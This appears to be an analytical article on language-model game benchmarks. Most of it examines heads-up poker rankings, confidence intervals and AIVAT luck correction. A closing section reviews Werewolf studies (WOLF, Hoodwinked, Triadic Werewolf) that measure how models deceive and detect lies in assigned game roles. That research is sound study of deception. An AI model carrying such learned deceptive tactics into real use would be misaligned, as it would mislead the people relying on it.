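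The middle row of the table matters most for individual matchups, because two models play only 20,000 hands against each other. A lead of 15 BB/100 between them could easily be luck, though the same lead in the overall ranking would usually be convincing.

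## Poker: the results, and where Gemini finished

GPT-5.2 won the poker round-robin by a clear margin. Gemini 3 Pro, which came first in chess and Werewolf, finished eighth of ten and lost chips overall.

| Model | BB/100 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +46.6 | 40 to 54 |
| o3 | +29.7 | 22 to 38 |
| Grok 4 | +27.1 | 15 to 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 | 12 to 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +12.8 | 6 to 20 |
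| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | +5.5 | 0 to 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10.1 | −18 to −2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | −15.2 | −19 to −11 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −19.2 | −27 to −10 |
| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 | −103 to −87 |

Across 180,000 hands, GPT-5.2 won about 84,000 big blinds and Gemini 3 Pro lost about 27,000. Gemini 3 Pro's whole interval is below zero, so bad luck is unlikely to explain its loss. Gemini 3 Flash did better than Pro and probably made a small profit, although its interval extends to zero.

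Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues sort the models into three tiers: the top three, the three with smaller profits, and the four that lost chips. First and last place are secure, but the division between Grok 4, in third place, and the middle tier is less certain than they suggest. They describe Grok 4's interval as largely separate from those of the middle tier, but it contains most of Claude Opus 4.5's interval.

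Combining two models' margins of error gives a rough test of whether the gap between them could be luck. Grok 4's margin is ±12 and Opus's is ±6, so the margin for the gap is √(12² + 6²), or about ±13. The actual gap is 9.5, so it could be luck. The same calculation for o3 and Opus gives ±10 against a gap of 12, so o3 is probably better than Opus even though their intervals overlap slightly.

The order of DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning is also uncertain. Gemini 3 Pro could plausibly belong anywhere from seventh to ninth.

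### The report that Gemini led every ranking

The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* covered the launch of Werewolf and poker and stated that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top spots "in all rankings". That is wrong for poker, where Gemini 3 Pro finished eighth and Gemini 3 Flash finished sixth.

Google hadn't made that claim. Two days before the poker leaderboard was due, Kelly ranked the two Gemini models first and second only in chess and Werewolf. Payne's 3 February article on the news site Chrome Unboxed still listed the "full, stable leaderboard" as due the next day.

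The scores in the table come from the September 2026 technical report. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues call them leaderboard metrics, but they don't say whether the poker figures are identical to those Kaggle released in February. They do say that their Werewolf ranking matches the one on Kaggle's site.

### How the models played before the flop

To explain the results, the team counted each model's actions before the flop, when players have seen only their own two cards. The player with the small blind acts first and can fold, call or raise. The player with the big blind then responds.

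- **Hands played** is the share of hands in which a model chose to put in chips beyond its forced bet. Poker players call this VPIP, for "voluntarily put money in pot".
- **Small-blind raises** is how often a model opened with a raise from the small blind. Players call this an attempt to steal, because the opponent may fold and give up the big blind.
- **Fold, call and re-raise** are a model's responses when it had the big blind and the opponent raised. The three add up to 100%. Players call the re-raise a 3-bet, counting the big blind as the first bet and the raise as the second.

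| Model | Hands played | Small-blind raises | Fold | Call | Re-raise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96% | 92% | 8% | 57% | 35% |
| o3 | 89% | 87% | 22% | 44% | 34% |
| Grok 4 | 92% | 95% | 13% | 31% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83% | 88% | 23% | 65% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 89% | 14% | 69% | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 69% | 72% | 34% | 50% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79% | 79% | 24% | 47% | 29% |
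| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 55% | 53% | 44% | 50% | 6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 81% | 84% | 23% | 45% | 31% |
| GPT-5 mini | 90% | 98% | 21% | 61% | 18% |

Gemini 3 Pro was the most cautious model by all of these measures. It played 55% of its hands, folded its big blind to 44% of raises and re-raised only 6% of the time. GPT-5.2 played 96% of its hands and folded its big blind to 8% of raises.

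Folding while waiting for good cards is expensive in two-player poker because each player posts a blind in every hand. At a table of nine, a player can fold for most of a round at no cost.

Gemini 3 Pro lost an estimated 19 big blinds per 100 hands by folding to raises from the small blind. It had the big blind in about 50 of every 100 hands, and its nine opponents raised from the small blind 87% of the time on average, so it faced a raise in about 44 of those hands. It folded to 44% of the raises and lost one big blind each time. The same calculation for GPT-5.2 gives a loss of about 3 big blinds per 100 hands. The difference of 16 is about as large as Gemini 3 Pro's overall loss per 100 hands.

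Playing more hands would not have saved Gemini 3 Pro all 16, since some of those cards were bad enough that folding was right. But Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that it also folded many hands that the other models and poker solvers (programs that calculate near-GTO play) routinely play. These include two low cards of the same suit that are adjacent in rank, such as a six and a five, or have one rank between them. These hands can become straights and flushes.

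### Why folding invites more raises

Frequent folding also gives the opponent a reason to raise with weak cards. Suppose the small blind raises to 6 chips, as GPT-5 mini did in the sample hand. This adds 5 chips to the 1 already posted, and if the big blind folds, the raiser wins the 3 chips posted as blinds. Suppose also that the raiser gives up against any re-raise, and that a call is followed by no more betting. Compared with folding, the raise gains on average:

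(fold rate × 3) + (call rate × (12s − 5)) − (re-raise rate × 5)

Here *s* is the raiser's average share of the 12-chip pot after a call. The raise makes money if *s* is above 25% with Gemini 3 Pro's rates, or above 64% with GPT-5.2's.

Even the worst starting hand, a three and a two of different suits, wins about a third of the time against random cards. The hands Gemini 3 Pro calls with are better than random, but an opponent needs to win only 25% of the time when called, so the opponent could profitably raise with almost anything. Against GPT-5.2, the same raise with weak cards would lose money. The real numbers would vary because these rates are averages over all opponents and raise sizes.

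This may help explain why GPT-5 mini, at the bottom of the ranking, won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro and 55% against Gemini 3 Flash but lost most of its matches against each of the other seven models. GPT-5 mini raised 98% of its small blinds, and the two Gemini models folded more than any others.

### Why playing more hands isn't enough

Among the nine models other than GPT-5 mini, those that played a larger share of their hands generally won more. The correlation between the share of hands played and BB/100 is about 0.75, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Including GPT-5 mini lowers it to about 0.2, because GPT-5 mini played 90% of its hands, more than o3, and lost more than any other model.

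Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues point out that GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2 both played very wide, yet finished 141 BB/100 apart. They also note that Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning both raised often, but one won overall and the other lost.

o3 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning are a closer match. They raised from the small blind 87% and 84% of the time, and in the big blind their rates of folding, calling and re-raising were all within about three percentage points of each other. But o3 won 30 BB/100 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning lost 19. Something other than how often they entered pots must account for most of that gap.

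The profitable models also responded differently to a raise. Grok 4 re-raised 57% of the time. It re-raised more often with its worst cards than the Claude models did across all their hands. The two Claude models mostly called, as Sonnet did with its queen and four in the sample hand. GPT-5.2 and o3 were in between.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues conclude that choosing the right hands before the flop is necessary but not sufficient, and that play after the flop may account for much of the difference between models. "Necessary" is a little strong, since Gemini 3 Flash folded a third of its big blinds to raises and still seems to have come out slightly ahead. The claim about play after the flop is plausible, but the statistics don't test it directly because they cover only the first round of betting. They also show how often a model raised but not how much it bet, so two models with the same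 raise rate might have bet very different amounts.

Researchers could test this explanation by splitting each model's winnings between hands that ended before the flop and hands that went further. If the explanation is right, o3 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning should have similar results in the first group and very different results in the second.

### GPT-5 mini did worse than folding every hand

GPT-5 mini lost 94.9 BB/100, whereas a player who folds every hand loses at most 75. Folding every hand would have saved it at least 20 BB/100, or about 36,000 big blinds over the whole round-robin. Luck doesn't explain the gap, because even the better end of GPT-5 mini's interval, −87, is worse than −75.

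A model can score this low without playing every hand badly. If it broke even over 99 hands and lost its whole stack of 100 big blinds in the hundredth, it would score −100. The matches against Gemini 3 Pro suggest that GPT-5 mini's opening raises were sometimes profitable, but it must have lost far more in larger pots.

### One weak player supplied most of the winnings

The ten scores sum to zero, apart from rounding, because each chip a model won came from another model. The six positive scores total 139.3 and the four negative ones total −139.3. GPT-5 mini accounts for 68% of the losses.

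On average, the other nine models got 10.5 BB/100 of their scores from playing against GPT-5 mini. That is almost as much as Claude Sonnet 4.5's entire score.

The models did not share these winnings equally. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues published the percentage of matches won for each pair of models, but not the chips won, so it takes an assumption to see what might have happened without GPT-5 mini. Suppose the two Gemini models broke even against it in chips, and the other seven won equal amounts. Its total loss over nine opponents was 9 × 94.87, or 854 BB/100, so each of the seven would have won 122 BB/100 from it. A model's score against the remaining eight opponents would be:

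(9 × original score − BB/100 won from GPT-5 mini) / 8

| Model | Actual BB/100 | Without GPT-5 mini (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +46.6 | +37.1 |
| o3 | +29.7 | +18.2 |
| Grok 4 | +27.1 | +15.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | +5.5 | +6.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 | +4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +12.8 | −0.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | −15.2 | −17.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10.1 | −26.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −19.2 | −36.8 |

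In this scenario, Gemini 3 Flash moves from sixth to fourth, passing both Claude models, and Gemini 3 Pro moves from eighth to seventh, even though no model played any hand differently. GPT-5.2 stays far ahead, so its first place doesn't depend on beating GPT-5 mini.

The true changes may be smaller. A model can lose most of its matches and still win chips overall, so the Gemini models may have won chips from GPT-5 mini after all. Anyone with the published hand records could replace the assumption with the actual figures.

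### Grok 4 won many chips but few matchups

Grok 4 finished third in chips but won more than half its matches against only three of its nine opponents. o3, with nearly the same BB/100, did so against seven, split its matches evenly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had a losing record only against GPT-5.2.

These two measures can differ because a match counts as one win whether the margin is one chip or several stacks. If a model wins 40 of 100 matches by an average of 150 big blinds and loses the other 60 by an average of 60, it gains 6,000 big blinds and loses 3,600, finishing 2,400 ahead. If each match lasts 100 hands, it scores +24 BB/100, close to Grok 4's score.

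Much of Grok 4's profit probably came from GPT-5 mini, which it beat in 90% of their matches, the most lopsided result in the tournament. A margin of 244 BB/100 in that matchup would account for Grok 4's whole score if it broke even against everyone else. That margin would be huge, but GPT-5 mini lost enough chips in total to make it possible.

Grok 4's results also varied more than any other model's. Its margin of error is ±12 BB/100, while Gemini 3 Pro's is ±4 from the same number of hands. The same backwards calculation as before puts Grok 4's result in a typical block of 100 hands about 260 big blinds from its average, and Gemini 3 Pro's about 90. This fits their styles, since Grok 4's frequent re-raising builds large pots and Gemini 3 Pro's frequent folding avoids them.

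BB/100 is the better measure of average profit, the goal set in the prompt. Match wins help show whether a model's success carries over from one opponent to another. GPT-5.2 did well on both measures and was the only model to win more than half its matches against every opponent, with win rates from 57% to 76%.

The results of some closer matchups are uncertain. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues don't define a match, but it is probably either a 100-hand episode or an episode and its mirrored copy. Each pair of models would then have played 200 or 100 matches, respectively, with a margin of error of about 7 or 10 percentage points around an even result. GPT-5.2's 57% is therefore a narrow lead, and GPT-5 mini's 55% against Gemini 3 Flash could easily be luck. GPT-5 mini's 65% against Gemini 3 Pro is harder to attribute to luck. Grok 4's record of three out of nine might also change if the matches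 were replayed, depending on how many of its matchups were nearly even.

### The streamed knockout

The winner of the knockout streamed from 2 to 4 February is harder to establish, because Kelly's announcement came before the final and Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues don't give the result.

The result would add little to the ranking anyway. Eight models entered, so the winner had to win three rounds. If each round had been a single match of the kind counted above, GPT-5.2's chance of winning all three would have been between 0.57³ and 0.76³, or 19% to 44%, so the best player in the field would probably have been knocked out. Longer matches would have improved its chances, but luck would still have mattered much more than over 180,000 hands.

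This knockout is also easy to confuse with PokerBattle, the smaller 2025 contest. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* is about PokerBattle, which o3 won after five days of play. Google's entrant was Gemini 2.5 Pro, so that result doesn't show how either Gemini 3 model did in the Kaggle event.

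## Poker tests run outside Game Arena

OpenAI's models also rank first in other poker tests, but the order below them changes considerably. One test better measures language models' absolute skill because every model plays against the same superhuman program.

### Playing a superhuman program

GTO Wizard, a company that makes poker training tools, lets researchers test their models against its own program, GTO Wizard AI, which learned by playing hundreds of millions of hands against itself and recalculates its strategy during each hand. In 2022 it beat Slumbot by an average of 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands over 150,000 hands. Slumbot had won the last Annual Computer Poker Competition, in 2018, and was the strongest opponent available to researchers at the time.

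For the GTO Wizard Benchmark of March 2026, Provost and colleagues had 13 language models play 5,000 hands each against GTO Wizard AI. The stacks were 200 big blinds, twice Game Arena's, and the models kept no record of earlier hands. The prompt identified the opponent as a solver and listed the legal actions and the smallest and largest bets allowed, which Game Arena leaves the model to work out. GTO Wizard AI plays close to GTO and doesn't adjust to its opponent, so the models had nothing to gain from studying its habits and only had to avoid mistakes.

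### How AIVAT removes luck

Raw results from 5,000 hands are nearly useless. With the spread seen in Game Arena, the margin of error would be about ±42 BB/100, and deeper stacks probably make it wider. Provost and colleagues therefore corrected the scores with AIVAT, short for "action-informed value assessment tool". It works in three steps:

1. The software knows GTO Wizard AI's strategy, so it can list every hand the program might have held and how likely the program was to bet the same way with each. The language model couldn't see those cards and would have acted the same against all of them. The software replaces the actual result with the average over all these hands.
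2. Before each new card, the software estimates the model's average winnings over every card that could come. It estimates them again once the card is known, and subtracts the change.
3. GTO Wizard AI often picks between actions at random, with known probabilities. The software treats each of these choices like a card and subtracts the luck in the same way.

To illustrate the second step with invented numbers, suppose two players have each put in 20 big blinds and can't bet any more. One card is still to come, and the model wins with 11 of the 44 remaining cards. On average it gets back a quarter of the 40 in the pot, for a loss of 10. If a good card comes, the model wins 20, which is 30 better than average, so AIVAT subtracts 30 and the model scores −10. If a bad card comes, it loses 20, which is 10 worse than average, so AIVAT adds 10 and the score is again −10.

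GPT-5.4's results show how large the corrections can be:

| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | BB/100 |
|---|---|
| Chips actually won | +29.1 |
| After averaging over GTO Wizard AI's possible hands | +5.5 |
| After subtracting the luck of the cards (9.6) | −4.1 |
| After subtracting the luck of GTO Wizard AI's choices (13.8) | −17.8 |

Claude Opus 4.6 also finished ahead in chips, by 20.9 BB/100, but its corrected score is −20.4. Based on chips alone, two language models would appear to have beaten a superhuman program.

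The estimates in the second and third steps don't need to be accurate. The probabilities are exact, so the corrections cancel out over many hands even if the estimates are poor, though poor estimates remove less of the noise. *AIVAT* (2016), the paper that introduced the method, includes a proof that the method favors neither player on average. The paper also reports that AIVAT cuts the standard deviation by about two thirds, so a test needs only about a tenth as many hands. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports a similar reduction of 68% over a million games of no-limit hold'em.

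### How much the models lost

Every language model lost. The table gives their corrected scores, along with the scores of two simple strategies that Provost and colleagues ran for comparison. For some models, it also gives the reasoning setting, which controls how much reasoning the model does before it answers.

| Player | BB/100 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −16.0 | 3.0 |
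| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | −17.8 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.3, high reasoning | −18.2 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −22.3 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.1 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −39.2 | 4.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −41.4 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | −57.5 | 6.9 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −60.0 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | −60.9 | 7.6 |
| *Folding every hand* | −64.6 | 1.7 |
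| GPT-5.4 Mini, no reasoning | −107.9 | 9.1 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 | 13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −189.7 | 15.3 |
| *Random actions* | −284.9 | 15.1 |

The order of the top five rows is uncertain. GPT-5.3 finished about 6 BB/100 ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, but the standard error of that gap is also about 6. GPT-5.3's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is nearly four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck.

GPT-5.4 lost 57.5 BB/100 without reasoning and 17.8 BB/100 at the highest reasoning setting. Game Arena ran every model on its developer's default settings, so its poker ranking may partly reflect how much reasoning each developer allows by default. More reasoning is also expensive. GPT-5.4's 5,000 hands at the highest setting cost $1,915 and took 636 hours of running time.

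Newer models have done a little better. In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) ran GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 against the same program in April and May 2026. GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 BB/100 (standard error 2.5) and Opus 4.7 lost 17.0 (standard error 2.8). No language model had won by June, according to GTO Wizard's *AI Poker Leaderboard*.

### Is that a professional's level?

Strong professionals win about 5 BB/100 against ordinary opponents, so a more useful comparison is how much good players lose to programs like GTO Wizard AI. Slumbot lost 19.4 BB/100 to GTO Wizard AI. The professionals who played Libratus lost 14.7 BB/100, and one of them, Dong Kim, later lost a luck-adjusted 16.5 BB/100 to a newer program.

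The best language models are in the same range. The comparison is rough because the programs differ in strength and Kim played only 7,500 hands, but it suggests that these models no longer make many more costly mistakes than a professional does against this kind of opponent.

A professional might still beat the models easily by exploiting their predictable play. Before the flop, GPT-5.3 re-raised only with its very best hands and called with almost everything else, so an opponent who noticed could fold most hands to its re-raises and lose very little. The benchmark can't measure how much such an opponent would win, because GTO Wizard AI doesn't exploit predictable play.

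### Does the order match Game Arena's?

Only three models played in both Game Arena and the GTO Wizard Benchmark.

| Model | Game Arena | GTO Wizard Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | +27.1 | −60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 | −22.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −15.2 | −30.1 |

Claude Opus 4.5 finished ahead of Gemini 3 Pro in both tests, although the gap in the second could be luck. Grok 4 was the best of the three in the first test and the worst in the second, where it did about as well as a player who folds every hand.

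Grok 4's habit of re-raising with weak cards may be the reason. It can work against opponents who fold too much or, like GPT-5 mini, play badly in big pots. GTO Wizard AI makes few such mistakes, and with stacks twice as deep, a failed re-raise can lose twice as much. The different prompts and reasoning settings may also have contributed.

GPT-5.2, the Game Arena winner, wasn't in that test, but it came first in Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025), in which 17 models played 20,000 hands at ten-seat tables. It also won Ohanian's *LLM Poker Arena* (2026), a hobby project in which six models played 1,000-hand matches against one another. Its margin there was 143 BB/100, but the field included older models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

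Vals AI ranks models with TrueSkill, a Microsoft rating system for games with many players. Each new model starts at 1000. GPT-5.2 scored 1131.8. Gemini 3 Flash ranked third, compared with sixth in Game Arena. DeepSeek V3.2, which lost chips in Game Arena, scored 1090.3, higher than many of the commercial models.

The ten-seat table probably helped Gemini 3 Flash, because folding every hand there loses only 15 BB/100, compared with up to 75 in a two-player game. Vals AI's scoring also favors survival, because players can't buy more chips after going broke and the ratings depend on the order of elimination as well as on chips. Vals AI found that both Gemini 3 models played conservatively, as they did in Game Arena.

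Some of the differences are surely noise. GPT-5.1 finished seven places below its predecessor, GPT-5, and a model that won one game could go broke early in another when the seats were rearranged. To reduce the noise, Vals AI first had ten models play ten sets of shuffled cards, each in ten seating orders, with 100 hands per game. This closely resembles duplicate poker, which Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues believed they were the first to use to benchmark language models.

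### What 3,799 hands can establish

The result of PokerBattle, an online contest held in autumn 2025, is less firm than it looks. Nine models played at four nine-seat tables with blinds of $10 and $20. Each had $100,000 in play money and bought in for $2,000 at a time. SweetSoftPillow's *AI Poker Tournament Results* reproduces the standings, which list 3,799 hands for each model.

o3 won $36,691, or 1,835 big blinds. Dividing by 37.99 blocks of 100 hands gives 48 BB/100. By the same calculation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 44 and Grok won 38. With a margin of error of about ±48 for this many hands, the contest can't show which of the three was best, and it barely shows that o3 was a winning player in that field.

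A single hand may have decided first place. In *LLMs Sit Down at the Poker Table*, Van der Hoeven describes a pot in which o3 had two aces and Gemini 2.5 Pro put in 500 big blinds ($10,000) with two queens. o3 appears to have won, and without that $10,000 it would have made about $26,700 and finished behind Claude and Grok.

Like GPT-5 mini, Meta's Llama 4 played badly. It lost its entire $100,000, slightly more than the top three won combined. The other models identified it as a weak player and tried to get into pots with it, so the standings partly reflect how much each model won from Llama.

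Smaller samples can give implausible results. In *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026), several models played 100 hands each against Slumbot, a program that once won the main computer poker competition. GPT-5 mini won more than two big blinds per hand, or over 200 BB/100, even though it did worse in Game Arena than it would have by folding every hand. With 100 hands, the margin of error is nearly ±300 BB/100.

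### The mistakes behind the losses

A small sample is still enough to find mistakes, because a model that misreads its own cards has made an error whether or not it wins the pot. Victoria Livschitz, a poker player who once founded a language-model lab, reviewed PokerBattle's hands and the models' written reasoning. Van der Hoeven reports that Livschitz also considered 3,800 hands too few for firm conclusions about which model plays best.

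She found that the better models played much like regular online players before the flop, with sensible raises and re-raises. Their play got worse once shared cards were on the table. They based their decisions on the hand they held and didn't account for the other hands they might have played the same way. Provost and colleagues concluded the same from the GTO Wizard matches.

The models hardly ever bluffed on purpose. Many apparent bluffs happened because a model had misread its hand as strong. Yet the models called bets on the assumption that their opponents were bluffing, which loses money against players who rarely bluff.

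The models also drew big conclusions about opponents from very few hands and made little use of the cards revealed at showdowns. This is a concern for Game Arena because its episodes are short. *Poker Arena* (2026), which tested seven models, suggests that a record of past play doesn't help them all equally. It improved the GPT model's results, made Kimi's worse and left Claude's unchanged. But the tournaments had only 1,000 hands in total, so these differences need a larger test.

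Some errors are much more basic. Provost and colleagues give these examples:

- GPT-4, looking at three fives among the shared cards, decided that both players had five of a kind and would split the pot.
- Gemini 3 Pro took the five of spades for a second queen of spades, a card that appears only once in a deck.
- Claude Opus 4.5 called the king of hearts and jack of spades a "suited" hand, meaning that the two cards share a suit.

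GPT-5.3 made the last kind of mistake in about 2% of its hands. Provost and colleagues think such errors explain part of the gap to GTO Wizard AI, but it is probably a small part. At that rate, each mistake would have to cost 8 big blinds to account for a loss of 16 BB/100, but two cards of the same suit are only slightly better than the same cards in different suits.

Most of the loss must come from models reading their cards correctly but making poor decisions. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) describes a "knowing–doing" gap, in which a model reasons its way to one action and then takes another. It also reports that models misunderstand facts and rely on rules of thumb.

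Li and colleagues tried to close this gap with software that handles part of the reasoning. At each turn, it classifies the model's hand, the shared cards and the betting so far. It then picks relevant advice from a library written by experienced players and usually limits the model to a few reasonable actions.

| Player | Plain prompt | With expert rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 | −5.7 |
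| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | −8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 | −8.7 |
| Rules with no language model | | −13.2 |

Following the rules alone, by always taking the first action on the list, lost exactly as much as using GPT-5.5 alone. Combining the two lost less than half as much. Opus 4.7's improvement is less certain because its score with the rules has a standard error of 6.4.

Li and colleagues argue that the models already know enough poker and need help applying it. Their experiment doesn't settle this, because the library also includes tables of how often to raise, call or fold particular hands, which a model may not have known. The experiment does show how much the setup matters, since the rules improved Opus 4.6's score by 12 BB/100, twice the gap between first and fifth place in the original GTO Wizard results.

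### Writing a poker program instead

In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark* (2025), Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues had each language model write a poker program instead of playing directly, and the programs then played one another at six-player tables. According to the project page, *huskyholdem bench*, the models write in Python, get five rounds of feedback to improve their code, and are ranked by the money their programs win.

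Claude 4 Sonnet came first. The best models generally wrote programs that played a balanced or aggressive style, while the weaker models wrote more defensive ones.

Having a model write a poker-playing program removes two handicaps that language models have when they play hands directly. A program can keep an exact record of its cards, and it can use a random-number generator to bluff at exactly the chosen frequency. But the model has to turn its ideas about poker into working code before it sees the hands, so a bad result may come from a bug. A model with a modest grasp of poker could also beat a better player by writing better code.

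A similar test with newer models, in the video game StarCraft, suggests that testing the code matters a lot. In McPheeters's *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (2026), each model had an hour to write a program that plays the game, and the number of practice games a model ran against strong opponents best predicted its score. GPT-6 Astra came first, but its programs won only 7% of their games against three of the best human-written programs.

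## Other tests of deception and hidden information

Kelly claims that Werewolf tests both deception and its detection. This is hard to check from win rates, because they also depend on ordinary deduction, the choice of night targets and the skill of teammates. The Game Arena team's behavioral measures barely differed between models, so they don't help either. Other researchers have measured deception or detection more directly, though some of their numbers are unreliable.

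### Separating talk from the rest of the game

*Hoodwinked* (2023) has language models play the same game with and without discussion. One player is a killer, and the survivors vote on whom to banish. They banished the killer in 55% of games with discussion and 33% without it, so talking helped the honest players more than the killer. The models are old, but the design would suit Game Arena. A silent version of Werewolf would show how much of the village's success comes from conversation and how much from the Seer and the Doctor.

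Foaster's Werewolf benchmark, which covers models from 2025, gives each model one Elo rating as a wolf and another as a villager. It can also record how players intend to vote before and after each message. If two players switch their intended votes to Alice right after a speech, the speech probably persuaded them, regardless of who wins the game.

But players can persuade others without lying, so counting false statements would miss most of what a wolf did in one Foaster game. The Seer correctly named the wolf, played by Grok 4 Fast Reasoning, on the first day. The wolf hardly disputed the accusation. It complained that the Seer was being hasty and divisive, and the village exiled the Seer.

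### Labeling each statement

Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025), in *WOLF*, tried to measure lying and detection one statement at a time. They ran 100 games with the same eight roles as Game Arena. After each statement, the speaker privately recorded whether it was deceptive and, if so, what kind of deception it was: leaving something out, distorting a fact, diverting attention or making something up. Every other player recorded whether the statement seemed deceptive and gave it a suspicion score from 0 to 1. The software then updated that player's suspicion of the speaker:

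New suspicion = 0.7 × latest score + 0.3 × previous suspicion

For example, if a player's suspicion of a speaker is 0.40 and the speaker's next statement scores 0.80, suspicion rises to 0.68. The speaker's latest two statements carry 91% of the weight.

Agarwal and colleagues presented the work at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025. They reported that werewolves made deceptive statements in 31% of their turns. Average suspicion of werewolves rose from about 52% in the early rounds to 62% by the end, while suspicion of villagers and the Doctor stayed between 44% and 46%. The difference became clear by the third round. If that is right, models get better at spotting liars as they observe them for longer, and a short game understates their ability.

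The rest of the paper makes this hard to rely on. Suspicion of werewolves rose by an estimated 1.6 percentage points per round, so a rise of ten points takes about six rounds, but the average game had only 3.4 nights. The final figures must therefore come from a minority of long games. The breakdown by role also contradicts the trend, because the Doctor attracts the most suspicion of all:

| Role | Statements | Speaker called it deceptive | Average suspicion |
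|---|---|---|---|
| Villager | 150 | 71% | 47.9% |
| Werewolf | 74 | 76% | 53.3% |
| Seer | 61 | 74% | 55.1% |
| Doctor | 39 | 69% | 60.8% |

In this table, werewolves call 76% of their statements deceptive, rather than 31%. The table covers only 324 statements, while the abstract gives 7,320. Agarwal and colleagues don't explain either difference or name the model that played.

A more basic problem is treating speakers' own labels as the truth. Ordinary villagers have little to hide, yet they labeled 71% of their statements deceptive, almost the same share as the werewolves. Agarwal and colleagues say the villagers were admitting to hedging and cautious omissions. If so, the label covers caution as well as lying. Labeling by role wouldn't fix this, because werewolves often tell the truth. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026), a study of Werewolf dialogue in Chinese, acknowledges that a speaker's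 role doesn't establish whether a particular statement is true.

A program could check whether some Werewolf statements are true without asking the speaker, because Game Arena's event log contains every role, investigation and save. For example, it could find each false claim to be the Seer and count how many players voted as if they believed it.

The detection scores in *WOLF* show some ability to detect deception, but not much. Overall precision was 72%, meaning that when a player flagged a statement as deceptive, the speaker had also called it deceptive 72% of the time. But speakers had called about 72% of all the judged statements deceptive, so flagging statements at random would be about as precise. The raw counts show slightly better detection than this, with players flagging 57% of deceptive statements and 44% of honest ones.

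### A player who wants to look guilty

*Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) adds a role called the Jester, who wins if the other players exile them, in which case everyone else loses. The Jester therefore tries to look like a werewolf. In ordinary Werewolf, a villager can do well by voting for whoever looks most suspicious, but here that vote can help the Jester win, so villagers also have to consider what each player wants.

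Mittal adapted the *WOLF* software for ten players: six villagers, a Doctor, two werewolves and the Jester. There is no Seer to give the village reliable evidence through investigations. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B each played 20 games, filling all ten seats. In half the games, the Jester's prompt included lessons the model had written after earlier games as the Jester.

| Model | Jester wins without lessons | Jester wins with lessons |
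|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The Jester won 55% of the 60 games, the village 37% and the werewolves 8%. The werewolves won at most 20% of games with any model, with or without lessons.

The werewolves' low win rate is weak evidence that they failed to understand the Jester, because they did no better without it. Mittal ran 11 more games in which GPT-4.1 played with an ordinary villager in the Jester's place, and the village won all 11. The Jester's effect is clearer in the village's win rate, which fell from 100% to 35% when the Jester was present.

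Even so, the villagers may not have reasoned badly. If they can tell that the two werewolves and the Jester are suspicious, but not which is which, exiling the three in random order wins only when the Jester comes last. That happens one time in three, close to the villagers' actual win rate of 35%. Mittal also had DeepSeek-V3.1 read the finished games and guess the hidden roles. It identified the Jester 25% of the time, no better than picking one of the four roles at random. A stronger judge might find clues that DeepSeek missed, but if there were none, thinking more about motives would not have helped the villagers much.

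Unlike the villagers, each werewolf knows who its partner is, so it knows that any other suspicious player is either an innocent villager or the Jester. Every role's prompt except the Jester's also warned that a suspicious player might be the Jester. Blending in with the crowd is normally good play for a werewolf, but the werewolves lose immediately if the Jester is voted out. GPT-4.1's werewolves still helped to vote the Jester out on the first day in 13 of 20 games.

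Mittal also counts killing the Jester at night as self-sabotage by the werewolves, which is more debatable. They could have killed a villager instead, but killing the Jester removes a player who could beat them at any vote.

Some of the lessons suggest that models do consider several points of view. One of DeepSeek's advised the Jester to look like a werewolf by voting against someone other than the main suspect, but to wait until the main suspect was gone so as not to look like a villager. Mittal found this kind of contrast in 15% of DeepSeek's lessons, 5% of GPT-4.1's and none of Llama's, and links it to DeepSeek's larger improvement. But that improvement, from three wins to seven, could easily be luck. In GPT-4.1's first 20 games, the lessons had seemed to lower the Jester's win rate slightly. When Mittal reran GPT-4.1 with shuffled roles and about 30 games per condition, they raised it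 from 63% to 93%.

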